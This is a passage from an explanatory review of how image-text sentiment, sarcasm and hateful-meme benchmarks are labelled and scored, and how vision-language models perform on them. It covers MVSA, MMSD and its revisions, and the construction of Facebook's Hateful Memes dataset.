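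A low score on one task doesn't prove that its label is the hardest to apply. The offensive memes all concern the 2016 US presidential election, so a model may fail on them because it lacks the political background. The sarcasm items are tweets with pictures, not memes in the usual sense, although the prompt calls each one a "meme". In every task, the prompt also supplies the words separately from the image.

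Lin and colleagues had a linguist check the labels to make them more reliable, and report keeping only the items on which the linguist agreed with the original label. This would tend to remove the borderline cases that show where one label ends. But the hateful-meme part contains 2,000 memes, as many as the complete unseen test set it comes from, so the check apparently removed none of them.

### Adding the scores together

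Both groups publish a total for each model, and the totals depend heavily on which tasks they included. In *MM-BIGBENCH*, Yang and colleagues add up accuracy on ten datasets. Six concern sentiment, either of a whole post or towards one thing it mentions, and only one concerns hate. The sum also gives a percentage point the same weight on every dataset, although random guessing would score about 50% with two labels and about 5% with the 19 labels of relation extraction.

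Including ScienceQA changes the order of some models. LaVIN-13B, which had special training for ScienceQA, totals 470.3, just ahead of Multimodal-GPT at 466.4. Without ScienceQA, Multimodal-GPT leads 430.1 to 392.8. Yang and colleagues partly dealt with this in *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* by adding a second total that omits ScienceQA, AlgoPuzzleVQA and MMMU.

GOAT-Bench has two overall scores that weight its five tasks differently. Overall accuracy counts every item equally, so the hateful meme task has nearly three times the influence of the offensive meme task. Overall F1 is the unweighted average of the five tasks' scores. GPT-4V does similarly on both, with 72.2% accuracy and 70.3% F1. Whether sarcasm belongs in a measure of abuse is a separate question that changing the weights cannot resolve.

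Whether the task includes sarcasm affects the ranking. LLaVA-1.5 beats Qwen-VL in overall accuracy, 65.8% to 63.1%, because it is much better at sarcasm (73.5% to 60.1%). Without the sarcastic tweets, many of which abuse nobody, Qwen-VL leads 64.3% to 62.8%, and the order of their average F1 scores also reverses. Someone using the published total to choose between these two models for finding abusive memes would pick the wrong one.

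## How is the sentiment of an image-text post tested?

Six of the ten datasets in the *MM-BIGBENCH* total concern sentiment, so that total depends heavily on how the makers of those datasets decided which posts are positive. The table shows the source of the labels in five widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels | Classes | If image and text differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSA-Single | 4,511 tweets after filtering | One annotator per tweet | 3 | A rule merges the two labels or removes the tweet |
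| MVSA-Multiple | About 17,000 tweets after filtering | Three annotators per tweet | 3 | A majority vote on each, then the same rule |
| TumEmo | 195,265 Tumblr posts | The poster's hashtags | 7 | One label covers the whole post |
| Twitter-2015 | 5,347 targets named in tweets | Annotators | 3 | One label covers each target |
| Twitter-2017 | 5,972 targets named in tweets | Annotators | 3 | One label covers each target |

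### MVSA: two labels merged into one

Niu (2016) built the first MVSA dataset, described in *Sentiment Analysis on Multi-view Social Data*, by collecting tweets that contained any of 406 emotional words, such as "happy" and "sad", and keeping those with a picture. An annotator saw each tweet's text and picture together and gave them separate labels of positive, neutral or negative. The dataset's official page, MCRLab's *MVSA*, now lists this version as MVSA-Single and offers a larger one, MVSA-Multiple, with three annotators per tweet.

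Neither version has a label for the pair as a whole, so researchers have to construct one. Niu did this by keeping only the 2,592 tweets whose two labels matched, or 53.2% of the 4,869 annotated tweets. The labels matched more often for tweets collected with words about happiness or caring (64.6%) than for those collected with words about inadequacy (46.1%).

Later researchers kept more of the data by merging the labels. Cheema, Hakimov and colleagues (2021), in *A Fair and Comprehensive Comparison of Multimodal Tweet Sentiment Analysis Methods*, set out the usual rule:

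- If the two labels match, the pair gets that label.
- If one is neutral and the other is positive or negative, the pair gets the label that isn't neutral.
- If one is positive and the other negative, the tweet is left out.

One of Niu's examples combines a photo of a smiling child with the news that she died the night before. If an annotator labels the photo positive and the text negative, the rule removes the tweet from the dataset. If the annotator instead reads the text first and finds the photo neutral, the tweet stays in as negative.

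*A Deep Multi-Level Attentive network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2020) explains that in MVSA-Multiple, the text and photo each get a majority label before the two are compared. If all three annotators call the text negative, while two call the photo positive and one calls it neutral, the majority labels are negative and positive, so the tweet is removed. If one of those two had called the photo neutral instead, its majority label would have been neutral and the tweet would have been kept. If all three had given the photo different labels, there would be no majority, and *TI-JEPA* (2025) removes such tweets too.

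Few readers would doubt that this post is sad, and the smile makes it sadder. Both labels are reasonable and the contradiction between them is the point of the post, although *TI-JEPA* describes contradictory labels as unreliable. The rule therefore removes many of the posts that would best show whether a model can combine an image with its text.

The rule also changes what the remaining labels mean. The merged MVSA-Single has 2,683 positive, 1,358 negative and 470 neutral tweets, compared with 1,398, 724 and 470 in Niu's matching set. In each of the extra 1,919 tweets, 43% of the merged dataset, either the text or the image is neutral. A model can label these correctly by finding the half that expresses a feeling and ignoring the other. The rule makes some sense, since a factual caption doesn't cancel the joy in a wedding photo, but it also labels an advertisement with a smiling person and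 a list of prices as positive.

Cheema and colleagues examined 150 tweets from MVSA-Multiple that their model had got wrong, and considered 70 of the labels open to dispute. Some "negative" tweets were smiling selfies with no negative words, and some "positive" ones were advertisements that expressed no feeling. This sample can't show how much of the whole dataset is mislabelled, because it contained only errors, where bad labels are likely to be concentrated, and the researchers had an interest in finding fault with the labels. But even a better model would be marked wrong for judging a smiling selfie positive if its label was negative.

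### Comparing scores on MVSA

Scores on these datasets are easy to overrate because answering "positive" every time gives an accuracy of 59% on the merged MVSA-Single and 66% on MVSA-Multiple. Cheema and colleagues' own model averaged 75.3% on MVSA-Single, about three points more than with the image alone. On MVSA-Multiple it averaged 66.4%, no better than always answering "positive", though its F1 score was higher.

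Accuracy also depends on which tweets are used for testing. Cheema and colleagues divided MVSA-Single into ten parts and tested their model on each in turn, and its accuracy ranged from 70.5% to 82.0%. Earlier researchers had drawn their test sets at random and not published them. When Cheema and colleagues reran one earlier model, FENet-BERT, it averaged 69.0% instead of the published 74.2%. A lead of two or three points in a table that combines results from different papers is therefore very little evidence that one model is better than another.

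Papers that use the same dataset may still test on different sets of tweets. *An Enhanced Dual Transformer Contrastive Network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2025) uses the 4,511 merged tweets, while *Leveraging Textual-Cues for Enhancing Multimodal Sentiment Analysis by Object Recognition* (2026) keeps only the 2,486 whose text and image labels match. The smaller set is probably easier because the text and image always express the same sentiment.

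*Leveraging Textual-Cues* also uses a better-designed dataset, in which every post has one label for the image, one for the text and one for the two together. The joint label makes a merging rule unnecessary, so the post about the child could stay. A tester could also separately score the posts whose joint label differs from the text label.

### Labels from hashtags and labels for targets

TumEmo is about 40 times the size of MVSA-Single because it needed no annotators. According to *Holistic Visual-Textual Sentiment Analysis with Prior Models* (2022), a Tumblr post goes into one of seven classes (angry, bored, calm, fearful, happy, loving or sad) if its hashtags contain certain keywords. Researchers then delete the hashtags that would reveal the class. Cai and colleagues labelled sarcastic tweets in much the same way.

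This method avoids the merging problem because the hashtag applies to the whole post, so it doesn't matter if the words and picture conflict. But a hashtag can mean several things. Someone may add "#sad" because they are sad, because they are posting a scene from a sad film, or as a joke. The seven classes also make scores hard to compare with those on MVSA, where a model doesn't need to tell anger from fear because both are negative.

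In the narrower test used by Twitter-2015 and Twitter-2017, the model predicts whether a tweet is positive, neutral or negative about one person or thing that it names. If a tweet names two, the model makes a separate prediction for each, as *VAuLT* (2022) describes. Neutral is the most common label, at 59% of the targets in Twitter-2015 and 46% in Twitter-2017, compared with 10% of the merged MVSA-Single, probably because people often mention someone without expressing an opinion of them. MASAD, which Yang and colleagues also use to test sentiment towards a target, has only two labels, positive and negative.

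### Four questions behind one label

"Sentiment" doesn't mean the same thing in all of these datasets. For example, a football fan might post a photo of the opposing captain, Rossi, lifting a trophy, with the caption "Rossi was magnificent. We never stood a chance." This post has at least four defensible sentiment labels.

| Question | Answer for this post | Closest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| What did the author feel? | Disappointment, so negative | TumEmo |
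| What does the post express? | Admiration and regret, so mixed | MVSA |
| What does a viewer feel? | It depends on which team they support | PerceptSent |
| What is the attitude to a named target? | Positive towards Rossi | Twitter-2015 and Twitter-2017 |

(PerceptSent, a set of images with several viewers' ratings, comes up again below.)

The datasets only approximately match the questions they are used to answer. *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis To Explore the Structure of Emotions* (2018) treats the emotion tags on Tumblr posts as "self-reported emotions", which is the best argument for using hashtags to study what authors feel. But people choose their tags for an audience and may not tag what they feel. MVSA's annotators could only infer what a post expressed, and some may have reported their own reaction instead.

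The instructions to annotators can mix the questions too. In the dataset with three labels per post that *Leveraging Textual-Cues* uses, annotators were told to label images of friendliness and solidarity as positive, and violence, racism and very vulgar comments as negative. A racist joke is therefore negative even if its author was happy. This is reasonable for a company that wants to find unpleasant posts, but the labels measure the content of the post more than anyone's feelings.

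A model that labels the Rossi post positive may have misunderstood it or answered a different question from the annotator. A prompt for "the sentiment" alone doesn't specify which question the model should answer.

### Several people in one picture

In *MOSABench*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) argue that Twitter-2015 and Twitter-2017 are too easy because most of their examples involve a single object, and unfair because the person named in the tweet may not appear in the picture. They therefore selected about 1,000 posts, mostly from these datasets, that name several targets who should all be visible. The model judges the sentiment toward two of them. It earns three points if both answers are right, one if only one is, and none otherwise. Because some models replied with long explanations, a second language model reduced each reply to its answer letters before scoring.

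Song and colleagues also measured how far apart people were in each picture. They ran software that draws a box around each person and took the two boxes with the highest confidence scores. The boxes could overlap, be close together or be far apart. The table gives F1 scores for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Overlapping | Close | Far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 72.8 | 74.1 | 69.5 |
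| ERNIE Bot | 69.8 | 69.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen-VL2-7B | 60.5 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| Gemini | 58.0 | 57.9 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 47.8 | 42.3 |

Eleven of the twelve models did worst when the people were far apart. (One passage in the paper says that accuracy falls when targets are close, but the results show the opposite.) The evidence that distance itself causes the errors is weaker than it looks. Every model saw the same "far apart" posts, only 98 of them going by the reported percentages, and these may be harder for some other reason. For example, people at opposite ends of a photo may also be smaller. The two people with the clearest boxes also aren't necessarily the two named in the text.

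Overall, GPT-4o judged both targets correctly in 34% of the posts and only one of them in another 26%, so about 47% of its individual answers were right. Answering "neutral" every time would have got about 49% right. mPLUG-Owl, a small open model from 2023, had an F1 score 25 points higher than GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o's score may partly reflect how the question is worded. The original labels record the tweet's attitude towards a person, but MOSABench prompts the model to "confirm the sentiment of X" or "judge the status of X", which sounds like a question about how X feels. Song and colleagues also describe facial expressions as crucial for the task. In the Rossi post the two readings agree, since he is happy and the tweet's author admires him. They would differ for a tweet that praises a crying runner-up, or one that only reports a result above a photo of a grinning winner. A model that went by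 faces would answer "positive" for the winner, while the label would probably be neutral. Nobody has tested whether this explains GPT-4o's score.

### Annotator agreement and the number of classes

PerceptSent can be used to test how scores change when people disagree. Five people rated each of its 5,000 images, mostly outdoor scenes, on a five-point scale from negative to positive. The images have no captions, so the results measure reactions to pictures rather than the meaning of image-text pairs.

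Da Silva, Harrison and colleagues (2025) used the dataset in an experiment in *Multimodal LLMs see sentiment*. They varied whether at least three of the five raters or all five had to agree for an image to count. They also varied the number of classes, using either the original five or three, with "slightly positive" merged into "positive" and "slightly negative" into "negative". The table shows F-scores for two models that classified the images directly, with no training for the task.

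| Raters who agree | Classes | Images | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 5 | 3,566 | 44.5 | 26.6 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 3 | 4,506 | 61.2 | 44.0 |
| All 5 | 5 | 446 | 75.8 | 60.7 |
| All 5 | 3 | 1,680 | 87.7 | 85.8 |

GPT-4o mini's score nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though the prompt design stays the same. Requiring full agreement raises the score more than reducing the number of classes does. A third model, MiniGPT-4, has no scores because it kept explaining the categories or giving mixed answers such as "Positive, but with some neutral elements". These answers could not be scored, although the mixed ones may have been the most accurate for some of the images.

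All five raters agreed on only 9% of the images when there were five classes, but on 34% after the classes were merged. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the strength of an image's sentiment rather than whether it was positive or negative.

Da Silva and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into two steps. GPT-4o mini first described each image, and ModernBERT, a smaller text model fine-tuned on such descriptions, then chose the label. This raised the score for three classes from 61.2 to 77.5 when at least three raters agreed, and from 87.7 to 95.8 when all five did. The May 2026 version of the paper adds tests with Gemini, Phi-4 and Gemma-4-E4B, and the results also support the two-step method.

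Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, *MMAFFBen*, which also lacks captions. They tested 20 models on sentiment and emotion in text, images and video, covering 35 languages. The image tasks use faces and photos of people in everyday situations, and for one dataset they cropped each photo to the person, which removes much of the scene. GPT-4o mini averaged 51.8 on text, 47.9 on images and 46.9 on video. These averages can't be used to tell which kind of input the model handles best, because the text average uses only F1 scores, while the other two combine F1 scores with correlations. A model that does well on both the text and the image tasks could still fail on the post about the smiling child, because none of the image tasks includes words that change what the picture means.

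### A weak model or an unsettled label?

A model may do badly on images that people disagree about because the model is weak or because there is no single right answer. The results of da Silva and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

With three classes, 2,826 of the 4,506 images had a majority label but not a unanimous one. If F-scores are treated as accuracies, a rough approximation, GPT-4o mini's scores of 61.2 on the whole set and 87.7 on the unanimous images imply about 45 on the rest. Three or four of the five raters chose the majority label for each of those images, so an individual rater matched it 60% to 80% of the time. That range slightly overstates the raters' performance because their own votes helped decide the majority. GPT-4o mini still did clearly worse, so disagreement among raters can't fully explain its lower score on these images.

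The same calculation for the two-step method gives about 67, which is within the raters' range. Some of the original shortfall must have come from the model, since a different method did much better on the same images and labels. But it may not have been a failure to understand the images, because fine-tuning also fits a model to how these raters separated neutral from negative, and a zero-shot model lacks this information.

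Above that level, a higher score is hard to interpret. If three people called an image negative and two called it neutral, a model that answers "neutral" agrees with 40% of the raters but gets no credit.

### Replacing single labels with distributions

One alternative is to keep all the votes. The image just described would have the label 60% negative, 40% neutral and 0% positive, and the model would have to predict those shares. A simple score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The table compares three invented models.

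| Model | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Scored on the majority label | Distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 40% | 5% | Right | 0.05 |
| B | 95% | 5% | 0% | Right | 0.35 |
| C | 45% | 55% | 0% | Wrong | 0.15 |

A and B score equally well on accuracy, while C fails. By the distance measure, however, C's prediction is closer to what people thought than B's, which is far too confident. C would be more useful than B to a company that wants to know how customers will react to a picture.

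Comparing a model's answers with the distribution of human labels requires more annotators per post than most of these datasets have. Even five votes give only a coarse estimate. If the public were evenly split between two labels, five randomly chosen people would all agree about 6% of the time. MVSA-Single has one annotator per tweet. MVSA-Multiple has three, but they labelled the text and the image separately, so neither dataset shows how opinion divides on the two together. The tester also needs a distribution from the model, which can come from the probabilities it assigns to each label or from asking it the same question many times.

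Whether a distribution is a suitable answer also depends on which of the four questions the dataset uses. A distribution suits the question of what viewers feel, because two viewers can react differently and both be right. It is less suitable for what the author felt. If three readers think the football fan was disappointed and two think he was pleased for Rossi, the 60–40 split measures the readers' uncertainty about his feelings, which the fan himself could resolve.

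## How is sarcasm between an image and its caption tested?

Most tests of sarcasm in text-image pairs use one collection of tweets or a revision of it. Cai and colleagues published the original, now called MMSD (Multi-Modal Sarcasm Detection), in 2019. *MMSD2.0* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) corrected it, and *MMSD3.0* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new dataset with several images per post. The three groups got their labels in different ways, which matters because an author and a reader can disagree about whether a post is sarcastic.

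### MMSD and its hidden clues

Cai and colleagues took their labels from hashtags such as #sarcasm. To keep other words from revealing the label, they discarded tweets that contained "sarcasm", "sarcastic", "irony" or "ironic" as ordinary words, or terms that often accompany sarcasm, such as "jokes", "humor" and "exgag".

These filters left subtler clues in the data. Qin and colleagues found that the sarcastic tweets still averaged more than one hashtag each, while the others averaged fewer than one. About 81% of the different emoji appeared in only one of the two groups. A model can use these clues without interpreting anything. RoBERTa, a language model that Qin and colleagues trained on the words alone, reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the best earlier system that also used the images.

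The tweets labeled non-sarcastic were a problem too, because a tweet without a hashtag can still be sarcastic. Many people expect readers to recognize sarcasm without being told.

### What MMSD2.0 changed

Qin and colleagues removed all hashtags and emoji, then hired annotators to re-examine every tweet labelled "not sarcastic". Three experts settled the cases that an annotator couldn't decide. The table shows how many labels changed, calculated from the class totals of the two versions.

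| Part | Non-sarcastic in MMSD | Relabelled "sarcastic" | Share relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 11,174 | 934 | 8.4% |
| Development | 1,451 | 83 | 5.7% |
| Test | 1,450 | 78 | 5.4% |
| Total | 14,075 | 1,095 | 7.8% |

Qin and colleagues re-examined over 50% of the samples and changed the labels of about 4% of the whole dataset, although they write that their correction changed over 50%. Fewer labels changed in the development and test parts, which Cai and colleagues had already checked by hand.

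Most scores fell, some of them sharply. Each system in the next table was trained and tested on the same version of the data.

| System | Input | F1 on MMSD | F1 on MMSD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Words | 92.5 | 76.2 |
| HFM, the model of Cai and colleagues | Words and image | 80.2 | 66.9 |
| HKE | Words and image | 84.1 | 72.3 |
| Multi-view CLIP, the model of Qin and colleagues | Words and image | 85.6 | 84.1 |
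| ViT | Image | 63.4 | 69.7 |

Qin and colleagues didn't test the removal of hashtags and emoji separately from the label changes. Since only about 3% of the test labels changed, the removal probably explains most of RoBERTa's drop in performance. ViT, which never had access to those clues, improved.

Because of the cleaning, models tested on MMSD2.0 also get less information than the tweets' readers had. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a tweet says "I love the traffic in this city so much" and ends with #traffic_jam, a hashtag that its author wrote but the cleaning removes. Some tweets may have lost their only sign of sarcasm but kept the label "sarcastic", because nobody re-examined the tweets that already had it.

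### Several images in one post

MMSD and MMSD2.0 have one image per post. Zhao and colleagues collected 10,833 posts with two to four images each, from Twitter and Amazon reviews. The joke in one post comes from comparing a photo of an American political activist with Count von Count, the vampire puppet from *Sesame Street*, so neither picture conveys it alone.

Zhao and colleagues had two of nine graduate students judge each post, rather than using hashtags as labels. The students could look up background information online. The texts average about 31 words, twice as many as in MMSD, and keep their emoji because emoji help express feelings.

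The dataset also contains sarcasm written by AI, which Zhao and colleagues included to reflect the spread of AI-generated content on both sites. Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote three sarcastic texts for the images in each of 1,444 real posts, and GPT-4o chose the best of the three on criteria such as naturalness. But all of these texts are meant to be sarcastic, and they could make up a third of the dataset's 4,296 sarcastic posts. A trained system might therefore learn a new shortcut, labelling posts as sarcastic because their text seems machine-written. Zhao and colleagues also tested both of the models used to produce these texts.

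Always answering "not sarcastic" gives 61.0% accuracy on the MMSD3.0 test set. Without training for the task, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 61.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-32B 71.9% and GPT-4o 72.6%. RoBERTa, trained on the words alone, scored 80.0%, and CIRM, which Zhao and colleagues designed and trained for the task, scored 85.2%. Shuffling the order of the images lowered CIRM's accuracy by less than a point, and leaving out the words that OCR had found in them lowered it by about three points.

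The newest system tested on this dataset also treats text and images separately. In *SEAF*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a multimodal language model to supply background facts about the people and things in a post, and add these facts to the post's text. They use the model's image descriptions only to measure how well the text and images match. They report that SEAF outperforms every method they compared it with.

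### Intended and perceived sarcasm

*Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) distinguishes between intended sarcasm, where the person who wrote a tweet considers it sarcastic, and perceived sarcasm, where a reader does. Hashtags record intended sarcasm, and annotators' labels record perceived sarcasm.

Suppose a hiker posts photos of a summit in thick fog with the caption "Worth the four-hour climb". The hiker may be joking about the missing view or may love fog. The table shows the label each dataset's method would produce before any manual checks.

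| What the hiker meant | Hashtag | How annotators read it | MMSD | MMSD2.0 | MMSD3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | None | Sarcastic | Not sarcastic | Sarcastic | Sarcastic |
| Sarcastic | None | Sarcastic | Not sarcastic | Sarcastic | Sarcastic |
| Sarcastic | None | Sincere | Not sarcastic | Not sarcastic | Not sarcastic |
| Sarcastic | #sarcasm | Sincere, once the hashtag is gone | Sarcastic | Sarcastic | Left out |

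MMSD2.0 therefore mixes the two kinds of label. Of the 1,037 posts labelled sarcastic in its test set, 959 got the label from the author's hashtag and 78 from annotators who perceived sarcasm.

*iSarcasm* (2019) measured how often authors and readers disagree about whether a tweet is sarcastic. Twitter users labelled their own tweets, and three other people then labelled the test set. By majority vote, these readers recognised 61 of the 87 tweets that were meant sarcastically. They also perceived sarcasm in 50 tweets that weren't. If their votes were scored as predictions of what the authors intended, the accuracy would be 83% and the F1 only 0.62. These labels concern text alone, and a picture could make the author's meaning clearer or give readers something else to misinterpret.

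A test of whether a model can recover an author's meaning needs the author's label, but a company that wants to know how the public will take an advertisement needs readers' labels. *iSarcasm*'s conclusion that researchers shouldn't trust labels from third parties is therefore too strong as a general rule. Researchers can also collect both kinds of label, as *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) does. In its dataset, 128 people responded to described situations, and both they and other annotators rated the responses' sarcasm on a six-point scale.

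The readers in *iSarcasm* also disagreed with each other, and Cohen's kappa between pairs of readers ranged from 0.36 to 0.39. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a review of sentiment research, describes low agreement as a common problem with perceived sarcasm. It suggests having annotators compare posts and pick the most and least sarcastic, which produces a ranking instead of yes-or-no labels.

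By contrast, the kappa is 0.811 for MMSD2.0 and 0.816 for MMSD3.0. The MMSD2.0 figure may be high partly because Qin and colleagues accepted only annotators who scored at least 85% on a practice set that experts checked. This selects people who already judge sarcasm alike. Their high agreement shows that they applied the label consistently, but they could all have misunderstood the hiker.

### Zero-shot results from 2024 to 2026

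*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested language models on text, but also tested three multimodal models on MMSD. GPT-4V did best, with an accuracy of 71.0%. Its recall was 96.5% and its precision 59.4%, so it found nearly all the sarcastic posts, but about four in ten of the posts it labelled sarcastic were not. A version of LLaVA that was fine-tuned for the task and retrieved similar examples reached 90.0% accuracy.

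GPT-4V labeled too much as sarcastic in some settings, but on CMMA, a dataset of Chinese conversations, it found only 17.6% of the sarcasm.

*Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on the MMSD2.0 test set. Qwen2-VL-72B was the most accurate, at 78.5%, while InternVL2-8B labelled every post sarcastic and scored 43.1%. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Understand Multimodal Sarcasm?* (Wang, Zhang and Jing, 2025) used the original MMSD, and its best model scored 65.9%. The paper calls that model GPT-4o, but it was the smaller GPT-4o mini.

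In *Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection*, Basnet, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on 3,000 posts from MMSD2.0. InstructBLIP had the best zero-shot accuracy, 64%. Gemma3 scored 60% zero-shot but 73% when the prompt included a worked example. More examples didn't generally help the other models.

The newest zero-shot result is for GPT-5.4. *Dynamic Gated Cross-Modal Fusion with Sarcastic-aware Contrastive Regularization for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on both MMSD and MMSD2.0. The last two columns of the table show what kind of mistakes the main models made. Most of these figures are approximations calculated from the published scores.

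| Test | Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Sarcastic posts found | Non-sarcastic posts called sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4V | MMSD | 71.0% | 97% | 45% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2-VL-72B | MMSD2.0 | 78.5% | 69% | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o mini | MMSD | 65.9% | 94% | 52% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | MMSD3.0 | 72.6% | 72% | 27% |
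| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | MMSD | 71.1% | 97% | 46% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | MMSD2.0 | 72.9% | 97% | 45% |

GPT-5.4 did no better on MMSD than GPT-4V had two years earlier, and it made the same kind of mistake. This is surprising, because *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* found that models with better general scores also tended to detect sarcasm better.

Unmarked sarcasm among the "not sarcastic" posts could explain some of the false alarms, but probably not most of them, because the relabelling in MMSD2.0 removed so few. GPT-5.4 called about 620 non-sarcastic posts sarcastic there, compared with about 670 in MMSD. Readers in *iSarcasm* also perceived unintended sarcasm, but in only 13% of the non-sarcastic tweets.

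The model may count any joke, or any mismatch between words and picture, as sarcasm. *PragMatch* (2026) was designed to test for this confusion. A prompt that asks about sarcasm may also encourage a model to find it. Guo and colleagues didn't test these explanations. Models newer than GPT-5.4 are now available.

Guo and colleagues' trained system reached 92.6% on MMSD and 89.7% on MMSD2.0. It scored about 20 points higher than GPT-5.4, but it was trained on the same kind of labels, so the gap doesn't mean that it understands sarcasm much better. RoBERTa scored higher still on MMSD, 94.0%, using only the text, but Guo and colleagues leave that result out of their comparison.

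Some recent papers still compare trained systems with much older models. *Focus on What You Need* (October 2026) describes GPT-4V as a strong proprietary model and reports 47.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMSD2.0, where always answering "not sarcastic" would give 57.0%.

### Asking for more than a label

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether models interpret sarcasm differently from one another, and whether one model can see a post in more than one way. They gave each model four tasks:

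- Choose "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic".
- Choose between those two labels and "neutral".
- Score how well the post can be read as sarcastic.
- Score how well it can be read literally.

Each answer had to include a reason. Chen and colleagues wrote three versions of every prompt that differed only in wording, and took a majority vote.

The models with over 70 billion parameters were generally less sensitive to wording than the smaller ones, but changing the task had a very large effect on some models. Qwen2-VL-7B labelled 46% of the posts sarcastic when it had two labels to choose from. Its scores implied that 98.6% were sarcastic when it was prompted for a sarcastic reading, and 0.5% when it was prompted for a literal one. The prompts included an instruction to give a low score if the requested reading was implausible, so these results suggest that its scores mostly followed the reading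 in the prompt. Qwen2-VL-72B was steadier, but its share of sarcastic posts still ranged from 63% to 12%.

Qwen2-VL-7B seems to have used "neutral" in place of "not sarcastic". It gave no clear verdict on 61% of the posts and called all but one of the rest sarcastic. Chen and colleagues instead interpret the Qwen models' frequent use of "neutral" as openness to ambiguity. The 12 models also disagreed about which posts were ambiguous, and they never all called the same post neutral.

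One post labelled sarcastic connects Valentine's Day with a photo of a car under repair. Qwen2-VL-72B classified it as "not sarcastic" in the first task and "neutral" in the second. When prompted for a sarcastic reading, the model described the contrast between romance and car maintenance, and when prompted for a literal one, it described the post as humorous.

Chen and colleagues conclude that sarcasm is subjective and that two labels are too few. They may well be right, but their results are weak evidence for it. A language model can write a plausible case for either side on request, which doesn't show that people would disagree. The disagreements between human readers and authors in *iSarcasm* are better evidence.

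### How far can the grades for explanations be trusted?

A model can guess the right label for the weather tweet, but it is less likely to guess the explanation that the dark clouds contradict the praise. Wang and colleagues therefore also had their four models explain 352 sarcastic posts from MORE, a dataset in which people had written a short explanation for each post. They graded the models' explanations by how closely the wording matched these human-written references, using three common measures. BLEU-1 is based on the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. METEOR can also match related word forms, and gives more weight to how much of the reference is covered.

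| Model | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 8.3 | 14.5 | 26.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 9.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| MiniGPT | 7.3 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8 | 10.8 | 25.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini explains sarcasm poorly, although it was the best of the four models at detecting it. But the ranking for explanations depends on the measure. InstructBLIP is first on BLEU-1 and last on ROUGE-L, while GPT-4o mini is last on BLEU-1 and a close second on METEOR. One would expect this pattern if GPT-4o mini gave longer answers, since extra words lower BLEU-1 even when they are correct.

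Word overlap can also give a wrong explanation a high score. Suppose the reference for the weather tweet is "The author is annoyed that the weather is so bad." The explanation "The author is pleased that the weather is so good" shares eight of its ten words with the reference but has the opposite meaning. "Dark clouds show they don't mean the compliment" is correct but shares only the word "the". No human judges rated the explanations in this test, so the scores can't show which model understood the posts best.

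The same problem affects the improvement Wang and colleagues report. They added a list of objects in the image to the prompt, and related concepts from a database of common knowledge (for example, "hospital" is linked to "sickness"). InstructBLIP's METEOR score rose from 7.9 to 30.4, but its explanations may just have used more of the expected words without being better.

The extra information raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy at detecting sarcasm from 65.9% to 75.3%. It also made the model less likely to label posts sarcastic. By calculation, the model wrongly labelled 28% of non-sarcastic posts as sarcastic, down from 52%, but it also found fewer of the sarcastic ones (80%, down from 94%).

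Basnet and colleagues scored human and model explanations of the sarcasm with CLIPScore, which measures how similar a text is to an image. They then subtracted the human explanation's score from the model's. LLaVA had the highest average difference, about +2.0, and Qwen-VL the lowest, −7.1. Basnet and colleagues describe LLaVA's explanations as the most faithful and human-like, but CLIPScore can't establish that. If a caption sarcastically praises the weather in a photo of dark clouds, "Dark clouds over a field" would probably match the photo better than an explanation of the sarcasm. Their published prompt template has a field for a "provided explanation". If that field contained the human explanation, the models could have reworded it.

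Both tests of explanation used only sarcastic posts, so a model that explains every post as sarcastic would not be penalised. Qwen2-VL-7B's results under the sarcastic prompt show that this is a real risk. A fairer test would include sincere posts, such as a photo from the summit by someone who loves fog, and have people check whether the model identifies them as sincere.

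## How is the detection of hateful memes tested, and how well do models do?

The first big sarcasm dataset contained shortcuts that its makers hadn't noticed. Kiela and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts in Hateful Memes, a dataset Facebook released in 2020 for the Hateful Memes Challenge competition. They matched hateful memes with benign confounders, which are harmless memes that differ from a hateful one only in the image or only in the words.

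### How Kiela and colleagues built the dataset

They started with more than a million images from public Facebook groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that weren't in English or that contained things like nudity or calls to violence. They also discarded memes with slurs, on the grounds that a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows. About 46,000 candidates remained, and the work on these had three main steps:

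1. Annotators looked for a stock photo from Getty Images that would preserve the meme's meaning, and put the original words on it. If they found no suitable photo, they dropped the meme.
2. Three other annotators rated each new meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or unclear. Specialists in hate speech settled the serious disagreements, and Kiela and colleagues discarded any meme on which the specialists disagreed too.
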